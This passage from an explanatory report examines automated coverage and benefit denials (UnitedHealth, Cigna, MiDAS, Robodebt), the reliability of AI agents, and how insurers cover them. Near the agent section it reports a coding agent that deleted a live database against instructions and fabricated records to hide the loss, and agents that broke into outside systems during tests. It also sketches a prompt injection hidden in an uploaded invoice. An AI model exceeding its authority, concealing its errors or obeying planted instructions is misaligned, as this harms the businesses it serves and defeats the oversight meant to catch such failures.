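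To separate machine error from human error, auditors would also need each record to include the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the time the reviewer spent on the file. A wrongful denial is the reviewer's error if the software recommended approval. If the software recommended denial and the reviewer agreed after ten seconds, the software made the error and the reviewer failed to catch it. A date on each document would show whether the crucial evidence arrived before the denial or only with the appeal.

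Independent doctors would have to re-examine a random sample of the unappealed denials to estimate how many were wrong, because even complete records would not show which ones were. Suppose they reviewed 400 unappealed skilled nursing denials and found that 120 (30%) were wrong. The true value of u would then probably lie between 26% and 35%, and the share of all denials that were wrong between about 38% and 46%, which is much narrower than 17% to 99%. At the $150 per case that the invented insurer's specialist charged, the reviews would cost $60,000, less than Medicare's average payment for four skilled nursing stays.

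The doctors should first judge each case using only the documents the insurer had when it denied coverage, then judge it again with any later documents. The first judgment would measure the quality of the insurer's decision, and the second would show whether the patient was entitled to the care. The doctors would also find any insurer policy stricter than Medicare's if they applied Medicare's rules instead of the insurer's.

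In 2022, HHS OIG examined individual cases and reported that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused some care that traditional Medicare would have covered. One insurer treated a physical therapist as out of network because its system had the wrong taxpayer number for the therapist. It noticed this programming error only after the investigators asked for data, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). HHS OIG now plans an in-depth review of a sample of case files on care after a hospital stay. If it draws the sample at random and includes denials that nobody appealed, it could estimate how many denials were wrong. A similar sample of approvals would show how often insurers pay for care that patients don't need, the waste that AHIP says prior authorization prevents.

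## Court files and public inquiries into automated refusals

Audits count refusals and reversals, but they rarely show what staff did before a refusal. Lawsuits and public inquiries can, because judges and commissioners can order organizations to hand over internal documents and employees to testify. Two US lawsuits, against the insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna, are still in progress. Much more is known about two government systems, one for unemployment benefits in Michigan and one for welfare payments in Australia.

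The lawsuits contain many allegations and few findings. Plaintiffs make allegations in a complaint, and the defendant admits or denies them in an answer. If the defendant asks a US judge to dismiss the case early, the judge generally assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim, so patients who win at this stage have not yet proved what the insurer did.

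### UnitedHealth's estimates of how long patients need care

The UnitedHealth case, filed in November 2023, is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Other patients and families are also suing.

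They object to nH Predict, software from naviHealth, the contractor whose denials the federal auditors examined. The software compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after hospital, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that it uses records of about six million patients and gives its estimate in days.

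Such an estimate can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit. Suppose half of the past patients who resembled a new one needed 17 days or less, and half needed more. If 17 days becomes the limit, about half of future patients like these will lose coverage too early, even though the software predicted a typical stay correctly. A doctor who knows why a patient is recovering slowly could allow for it. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, which would lead the software to underestimate what patients need.

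The patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, and that employees who didn't follow its estimates could lose their jobs. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the estimated number of days. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment, since 1% of a 20-day estimate is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across patients, staff could have given one person an extra week only by shortening other people's stays.

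### The alleged 90% error rate

In their complaint against UnitedHealth, patients allege that over 90% of denied claims, and over 80% of denied requests for prior authorization, are reversed on appeal. They argue that UnitedHealth must therefore have known that its AI software was inaccurate. Social media posts have described the 90% figure as the AI's error rate, but in the complaint it is an overturn rate.

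The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. If both figures are right, 20 patients appeal out of every 10,000 denials and 18 win, but those appeals are almost no evidence about the other 9,980 denials. The 0.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the 18% appeal rate that the federal auditors found for skilled nursing.

The patients say that when someone wins an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issues another denial, and keeps doing so until the person gives up. Each win would raise the overturn rate, even if the person eventually lost the care.

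The patients also allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that get close to the end of the four-stage appeals process, so that none can reach a court. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four stages, which Medicare law normally requires before a lawsuit. The judge excused them because, if the allegations were true, continuing to appeal would have been futile.

### What the UnitedHealth case can establish

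In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims. Federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers make coverage decisions, so he could not use state law to judge whether the denials were reasonable. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

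The case against UnitedHealth is about who made the decisions. It may never establish how many denials were wrong, and UnitedHealth could win or lose regardless of how many were. Insurers could avoid this kind of claim in the future by no longer promising that people decide.

UnitedHealth's description of its own practice has changed during the case. In July 2024, it denied any use of nH Predict. In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth Group denied every allegation it did not expressly admit. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows that by early 2026 UnitedHealth was arguing that it had not used the software before July 2019, and that the patients were wrong to assume the software makes coverage decisions. The first argument implies that UnitedHealth did use the software for something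 after that date. The company has also named the medical directors who reviewed the plaintiffs' claims, and the remaining dispute is mainly about whether those doctors reached their decisions independently.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued that order in March 2026 to settle which documents UnitedHealth must give the patients' lawyers. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reported that she granted requests at least partly in six of seven categories. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much the company expected to save by buying naviHealth. It must also produce the records of its internal AI Review Board, along with performance evaluations and disciplinary records for the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. The staff records could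 show whether anyone enforced the alleged 1% target and whether it applied to each patient.

However, UnitedHealth may withhold the software's source code and data, and the rules and medical guidelines behind it. Without these, the patients' experts can't run the software on old cases to measure its errors. The case could therefore reveal a great deal about the pressure on employees but little about how accurate the estimates were.

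Elkins also excluded documents about inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, because the company stated in a declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for them. The patients offered no evidence against this. These two kinds of care had the highest denial rates in the federal audit. If the declaration is right, nH Predict can't explain those rates, and insurers can refuse most requests for expensive care without it.

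UnitedHealth had produced more than 60,000 pages by the time the court moved its deadline to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In September, the court let the company add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients had objected that the deadline for changes had passed over a year earlier. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the patients to name their expert witnesses by October 14. The court has not yet ruled on whether doctors or software made the decisions. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over its alleged use of nH Predict.

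### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis," is much simpler than nH Predict. It uses a fixed rule to compare the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code and pick out combinations that Cigna's policy doesn't cover. Cigna applies it to claims for care that patients have already received. If a doctor's office enters the wrong diagnosis code, PxDx may reject the claim for a test that the patient needed. A reviewer who opened the medical record could notice the mistake.

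The patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches without opening the files. Citing reporting by ProPublica, they allege that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

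At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. A doctor could average 1.2 seconds by spending two minutes on one file and signing the next 99 unread, so the average doesn't prove that nobody read any files. But in that case, nearly all the patients would still have received an automated decision.

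Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denies the allegations about speed and unopened files. It admits using PxDx to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether some services are medically necessary. A spokesperson said PxDx does not use AI and applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025).

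Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference to a patient whose file nobody opened. Cigna has a better argument in the low cost of the tests, since carefully reviewing a small bill may cost more than it saves. Suppose a test costs $200, a five-minute review costs $12.50, and reviewers catch half of the wrong denials. If 2% of denials are wrong, preventing one costs $1,250, far more than the price of the test. If 20% are wrong, preventing one costs $125, and the review is worth paying for. The alleged number of denials and the time spent on them don't show which error rate is more accurate.

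According to the patients, their Cigna plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument, ruling that the promise could not mean an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm. His interpretation of the promise holds however Cigna's doctors really worked, but whether Cigna broke the promise depends on those facts and remains for trial.

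Drozd also ruled that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because the evidence before him indicated that Cigna had not used it on their claims. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first plaintiff named in the case. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none about these patients' claims. The patients had no evidence to the contrary.

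According to the complaint, another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a denial letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he learned what PxDx was only from a ProPublica article in 2023. Drozd dismissed two of his three claims because they were filed too late. Cigna has since denied sending him the letter described in the complaint. Patients can hardly contest the lack of human review if they don't know how the insurer decided.

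By August 2026, the only remaining plaintiffs were Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a larger group. The court has set the trial for November 30, 2027. A separate case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

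### Fraud findings in Michigan

Neither lawsuit has produced a measured error rate, but Michigan's unemployment agency measured one for its own system. In October 2013, the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find people who had obtained benefits by fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information.

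People could automatically receive a fraud finding if they didn't reply to the questionnaire within ten days or if the software treated their answers as signs of guilt. Many never saw it because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer used. The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. It could also take money from people's wages and tax refunds.

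Some discrepancies came from how MiDAS calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have had undeclared wages while unemployed.

After claimants sued, the agency reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. It reported results separately for findings made by software alone and findings in which an employee played some part.

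| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings had put the error rate at 93%, a figure that news reports often repeat. In both reviews, a finding counted as wrong if the agency found no fraud. Some of the people accused may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

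The table doesn't show what share of the software's errors employees caught, because it leaves out people whom the software flagged and employees cleared. Suppose the software flagged 1,000 people, of whom 850 were innocent, and passed them all to employees. If the employees confirmed all 150 real frauds, they would have to clear about 730 innocent people, or 86% of the software's errors, to bring the error rate down to 44%. But if the employees received cases in which fraud was more likely from the start, they might have caught none of the errors. To measure the employees' effect, the agency would have had to assign flagged cases at random to software alone or to an employee.

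Even with an employee involved, more than four in ten fraud findings were wrong, far too many for an accusation with such heavy penalties. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. The welfare agency calculates benefits every two weeks from what a person earned in those two weeks. Tax office records showed what each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared these records with the earnings used to calculate benefits to find people it had overpaid. If a person didn't provide more detailed information, the system divided the longer-term income evenly among the two-week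 periods.

Mia is an invented claimant under simplified rules. The full benefit is A$500 every two weeks. She can earn A$100 in each two-week period without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. For the first half of the year, Mia earns A$2,000 every two weeks and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the rest of the year and correctly receives the full benefit for 13 two-week periods. Her earnings for the year total A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 per period.

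| For each two-week period in the second half of the year | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 periods, the system calculates a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owes nothing. The scheme often added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the total to A$6,435. The arithmetic is correct, but averaging is reliable only if a person earns the same amount in every period, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

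Before Robodebt, employees investigated about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. The new system removed most of this checking and, at its busiest, sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. One letter from her old employer could have shown that Mia didn't owe the money, but the government no longer asked for it. If she couldn't find the evidence or never opened the government's letter, the government treated her as owing the debt.

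A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." She found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The commission also heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

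Appeals did little to stop the scheme. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that an average was not enough to prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have set a public precedent, and kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped only after conceding in a 2019 Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was invalid. In 2020, it promised to refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts.

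### Why nobody corrected the errors sooner

All four systems allegedly or demonstrably reduced human review to little or nothing and left the people affected to correct the errors.

| System | Part a person played | What the affected person had to do | Who gained from a wrong decision | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Medical directors reviewed cases but allegedly had to follow the estimate | Appeal, perhaps repeatedly, while paying for care or going without | Insurer | Alleged and denied |
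| PxDx | Doctors allegedly signed batches of denials without opening files | Find out how the insurer had decided, then contest the bill | Insurer, or an employer that funds the plan | Use admitted; unopened files denied |
| MiDAS | None in about 40,000 findings, some in 23,000 | Answer a questionnaire within ten days | State agency | Errors confirmed by the agency |
| Robodebt | Employees stopped checking most cases before a debt was raised | Find old payslips | Government | Findings by a royal commission |

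These weaknesses make one another worse. When employees don't open the files, only the people harmed by an error can spot it. If they also have to prove the error, many give up or never reply, and the two government systems treated silence as confirmation of the accusation. With few successful challenges, managers see little sign of a problem, and the money coming in makes the system look successful. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016, although many of the fraud findings behind that growth were wrong.

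A small audit would have exposed the problem in Michigan. At an error rate of 85%, even an auditor who recognized only a tenth of the wrong findings would have had a 99% chance of noticing at least one among 50 randomly chosen files. Comparing a few averaged incomes with real payslips would have revealed Robodebt's fault just as easily. Both governments could have discovered these errors without better software if someone had had a reason to open the files and the authority to stop the system.

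### Why these cases don't show how common such failures are

These four cases became public because many people complained, journalists investigated or lawyers saw grounds to sue. Systems that work well rarely end up in court, and people seldom sue because software wrongly approved their claim. Court files therefore can't be used to work out how common failure is without knowing how many organizations use similar software. Four scandals among 20 organizations would suggest that failure is common, but among 10,000 it might be rare.

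Some failures also stay hidden. The Cigna plaintiffs rely on facts that became public only because reporters obtained them, and Robodebt continued for more than two years after the first tribunal rulings against averaging. Counting known scandals therefore gives a minimum number of failures, but not the share of systems that fail.

The files also provide little evidence of whether people working without software would have done better. Australia's earlier investigations used real payslips but covered far fewer cases, and Michigan's review had no comparison group of fraud findings made entirely by employees, without a flag from the software.

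## AI agents that take actions, and what insurers will cover

The systems in these court files made one kind of finding from a fixed set of records. An AI agent takes a series of steps, choosing each one based on what came before. An insurer's claims agent might read a customer's report, look up the policy, ask a garage for an invoice, compare it with the photographs, decide the amount, pay it and close the file. A reviewer who sees only the closed file is too late to stop the payment, and may not notice if the agent looked up the wrong policy.

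### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error spoils the task. Its chance of completing 20 steps correctly is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

It therefore fails nearly one task in five, although it is almost perfect at any single step.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | Under 1% |
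| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that takes 20 steps would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time to match the 2% error rate of the hypothetical insurer's software.

Errors are rarely independent, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than this. It is higher if the errors are concentrated in the same tasks. If they all occurred in the 1% of tasks with unreadable records, the other 99% would succeed. Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes, and one that repaired half of them would complete about 90% of its 20-step tasks. But a reliability figure from short, separate tests may not hold late in a long task, when the agent has more to keep track of. If reliability started at 99% and fell by 0.1 percentage points with each step, only 67% of tasks would succeed.

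An insurer can avoid guessing about independence by testing tasks from start to finish. If 150 tasks ran without an error, the insurer could conclude from the earlier rule for clean audits that the failure rate is below about 2%.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete about half of tasks that take a person an hour, and 80% of tasks that take about 15 minutes. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks would imply 80% on 19-minute tasks and 99% on tasks shorter than one minute.

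Those task lengths are now far out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, says the length of task that agents can manage is doubling roughly every four months. If that pace continued and the 2025 gap stayed the same, agents would take about eight months to go from 50% to 80% reliability on a given task. Assuming a constant risk of failure per minute, going from 50% to 99% would take about two years. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. Still, insurers shouldn't assume from a headline about day-long tasks that agents complete them reliably.

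### Actions that cannot be undone

An AI agent can do harm before it finishes a task, while a model that only scores a claim does no harm until somebody acts on the score. In 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites similar cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents destroyed databases or erased users' files with a single command.

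Agents also exceeded their authority in more serious ways in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, each disclosed that agents undergoing security tests had broken into outside organizations' computer systems.

Replit's agent was told not to make changes, but it still had the access it needed to make them. Removing that access is a stronger safeguard than an instruction. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of these things: read material from untrusted outsiders, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The claims agent described above does all three. A dishonest customer could hide an instruction in an uploaded invoice, and the agent might obey it and send money or another customer's records. To follow the rule, the insurer could use separate programs to read the invoice and make the payment,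 or have an employee approve the payment.

The employee's approval should come just before the irreversible step, because a review at the end can't undo it. Under the cost rule, approval is easier to justify for deleting a medical record than for sending a small payment. Someone also has to check for errors, because agents often fail without any visible sign. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent may keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

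### Qualifying an agent that can refer cases

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide whether an agent is fit for a particular job when a person can take over some of its cases. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patients' records. One audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the relevant blood tests, apply the medical standard, and give a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. It could also answer that the record lacked the necessary data or was medically ambiguous.

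The agent finishes every audit. If its confidence is above a threshold, its verdict stands, and otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the automation rate, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it handles itself, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The method searches for the lowest-cost threshold that meets a chosen target for R.

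Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose a threshold, requiring R to exceed the target by five percentage points. They then tested that threshold on the other half, where an agent qualified only if the lower confidence bound on R was at or above the target. Because they tested only one threshold, chosen beforehand, on new cases, they didn't need Learn-Then-Test's correction for trying several.

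Two systems with nearly equal accuracy needed different amounts of review. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 had to refer 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews. An organization that chose between them on accuracy alone would have had no reason to expect this difference.

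However, an agent that qualifies in this test can still often be wrong on the cases it keeps. If both systems had barely reached the required 81% on the first half of the cases, about 25% of the verdicts GPT-5.4 kept and about 23% of those Sonnet 5 kept would have been wrong. Most of the improvement in R would have come from the reviewers. An insurer worried about patients whose cases no one reviews should therefore set a separate limit on the selective error rate.

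No clinician reviewed any of the referred cases, either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, so no system could reach a target above 90%. That assumption may be too high if the referred cases are harder than average. Their method also calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an agent would still qualify, which an organization could compare with its own staff's record.

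The audit agents only read records and wrote reports, so the researchers could save each agent's work once and try many thresholds on it. When a person can interrupt an agent midway, the interruption changes what the agent does next, and the researchers would have to run or simulate each way of supervising it separately. Their framework allows for this, but the clinical test didn't include it. A material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases also requires a new test. Chatrath and most of her colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and could benefit if such tests became standard.

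### What an insurer needs before it can cover an agent

Insurance is another source of evidence about how far AI agents can be trusted. An insurer that covers an agent's failures loses money if it overestimates the agent, while the company selling the agent may not. To set a price, though, the insurer needs records of similar past losses, losses that mostly happen independently of each other, and a way to keep customers from becoming careless once they are covered.

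Insurers can usually price a risk because they have already paid for many similar losses, but Lior (2022) noted in *Insuring AI* that they may not have this experience with AI. She nevertheless argued for adapting existing policies, since insurers and regulators lacked the knowledge and time to design new ones. Four years later there are more incidents to study, but the record goes out of date quickly. A company may replace the model inside its agent several times before a lawsuit about the first version ends. Many suits also settle privately, so outsiders never learn the cost.

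From the available figures, AI failures seem to be getting rarer relative to use, while the worst ones are getting more expensive. Trout and colleagues report that public measures of AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, though they caution that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period, the notable cases went from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. A falling incident rate may not reduce an insurer's losses if a single claim can cost more than all the others together.

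Losses from AI may also arrive together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies wouldn't solve this. Let q be the chance of a shared fault in a given year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

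q × (1 − q) × (expected loss in a bad year − expected loss in a normal year)²

Suppose q, the chance of a shared fault in a given year, is 1%, and the expected loss per customer is $10,000 in a normal year and $500,000 in a year with a shared fault. The average over all years is $14,900. But the standard deviation stays near $49,000 per customer, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. The insurer would have to hold a large reserve, buy reinsurance or refuse to cover shared faults.

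This danger is smaller because model companies run several models that fail in different ways, many businesses keep a second supplier ready, and developers repair known weaknesses quickly. None of this would help much if a weakness affected every supplier's models.

Carelessness after buying insurance is called moral hazard. A company might stop reviewing the payments its AI agent makes, because the company saves the reviewers' wages and its insurer bears the losses. The insurer can make the company pay the first part of each loss, or refuse to pay unless the company kept up agreed checks. These conditions are hard to enforce if the insurer sends a questionnaire once a year and the company changes its agents every month. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said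 it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. "Adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", so the two answers may conflict less than they seem.

### Exclusions and policies written for AI

Insurers didn't intend most of the cover they provide for AI agents. In March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to agents was in policies with no wording about AI, according to figures cited by Trout and colleagues. An insurer may have to pay under an older policy for professional mistakes when an agent makes the mistake, even though it didn't consider agents when it set the price. Insurers call this silent cover. It can't be evidence that they trust agents, because they didn't choose to provide it.

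Insurers have begun to close this gap. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, filed optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. State regulators had approved over 80% of such filings by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but doesn't show how many customers' policies include one.

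The standard wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. This definition applies equally to a program that drafts a letter and an agent that sends money. Insurers would probably treat these risks differently if they had measured both, so the broad definition suggests they are avoiding risks they can't yet price.

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI failures, as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. Separate policies can cover invented answers, leaked data, copyright infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe this cover as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and estimate that the largest users would need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

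They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, to avoid thousands of claims at once. Suppose an AI claims agent refuses a payment because of a clause that doesn't exist. The exclusion could apply if the language model made up the clause, but the loss might be covered if an employee had given the agent an outdated policy document. To find the cause, an investigator would have to ask the model the same question without the company's software, then check which documents the agent had used. A company without detailed logs could have trouble proving its claim.

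*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is largely a plan for making agents easier to insure. It proposes using tests where loss records are missing. Ordinary trials would estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks would show how bad a failure could be. Underwriters would also ask whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it, and how often reviewers overrule it. According to the paper, cover for the largest companies could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate enough.

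Four of the authors, including the lead, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains one of the four agent safety standards that the report compares. The report discloses this conflict of interest. Other authors work for insurers, insurance brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could gain from a larger market. The report's account of exclusions and low limits is more persuasive than its forecast, because it describes a market that doesn't yet trust agents as much as the authors would like.

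### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and colleagues tried to price agents using traces, which are logs of every action an agent takes. They argue that an insurer can't set one price for a model, because the same command may be harmless in a test and ruinous in a bank. Their method scores each action by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, and other features. An agent that only reads files can't produce a claim under these rules. The method combines the score with facts about the customer to estimate the expected claim:

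expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a loss and S is its size. D is the deductible, the part the customer pays first, and C is the limit, the most the insurer will pay. The customer also pays a share ρ of the remainder, and v is a factor that reduces the claim to allow for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing a $60,000 loss, the deductible is $10,000, the limit is $100,000, ρ is 10% and v is 80%. The expected claim is $360.

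In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, charging every customer the same price was off by an average of $17,700 per task. Using the traces to set prices reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Careful or low-risk customers would leave such a market, and the price would rise for those who stayed. But the researchers wrote the rules that determined the simulated losses, and trace-based pricing had a built-in advantage because it used the same information as those rules.

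The study also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents. Accurate pricing alone didn't reduce the worst losses, because a premium only changes who pays for them. Sending a task to review when the expected saving exceeded the cost of review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, and 18.8% of tasks were reviewed. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but intervened in 51.3% of tasks.

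Xu and colleagues used real traces but estimated the dollar losses from 31 public cases because no insurer's claims data were available. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the study's labels unchanged, which supports the rules but doesn't show that the dollar estimates are accurate. On 5,000 coding traces, the risk score would rank a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The 72% reduction is therefore an estimate of what review might save if the assumed losses were accurate.

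Better prices didn't keep the simulated insurer solvent either. In one version, premiums covered claims and costs only 4.5% of the time. Adding a large charge for the worst losses raised that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The researchers also limit their method to agents with a fixed job and restricted permissions, which might include one that only settles windshield claims. The method wouldn't suit an agent that can use any tool for any purpose, because its past actions would do little to help predict its next ones.

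### What a premium can show

A low premium may mean that an insurer has measured an agent's failures and found few. It may also mean that the insurer wants to win customers before its rivals do, or doesn't know what it is covering. Cyber insurance premiums, for example, were a poor guide to risk before ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. According to Trout and colleagues, competition had weakened insurers' ability to demand basic security from their customers, and premiums jumped when the surge came.

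Nuclear insurance is a more encouraging precedent. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a US government report estimated one in every 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. They had very few accidents to learn from, but they employed engineers and inspected the plants. An insurer that tests an AI agent and examines its logs before covering it might likewise learn more about the agent's risk than past losses alone would show.

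An insurer's refusal to cover an agent is just as ambiguous. The insurer may think the agent is unreliable, or it may accept that the agent rarely fails but be unable to afford thousands of claims in one week. In the second case, the agent could still be a better choice than a person for handling an ordinary claim. Similarly, a company could buy cover with a $50 million limit for an agent that makes many small mistakes, because the limit reflects how much the insurer is prepared to lose.

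Premiums also leave out losses that nobody claims. Suppose an agent wrongly denies care to 1,000 patients, each of whom loses $20,000, and only ten sue and recover their losses. The patients lose $20 million in total, but the liability insurer pays $200,000 plus legal costs. A premium based on those payouts would make the agent look about a hundred times safer than it was for patients.

The most useful pricing evidence would be the difference between premiums for the same agent with and without human review. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on their engineers' findings. If an insurer with several years of paid claims offered a similar discount for having a person approve an agent's payments, its size would indicate how much that approval was worth to whoever pays for the errors. Agents don't yet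 have anything close to the claims record that driverless taxis have built up over millions of miles.

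## Which decisions the law reserves for a person, and why

The law sometimes requires human review whatever the software's error rate, so an insurer can't always choose between automation and review by comparing their costs. In California, software may not refuse an operation on medical grounds even if it makes fewer mistakes than the insurer's doctors. Accuracy alone is a weak reason for such a rule, because reviewers often miss software's errors and can replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Other reasons for wanting a person to decide would apply even if people and software were equally accurate.

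### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

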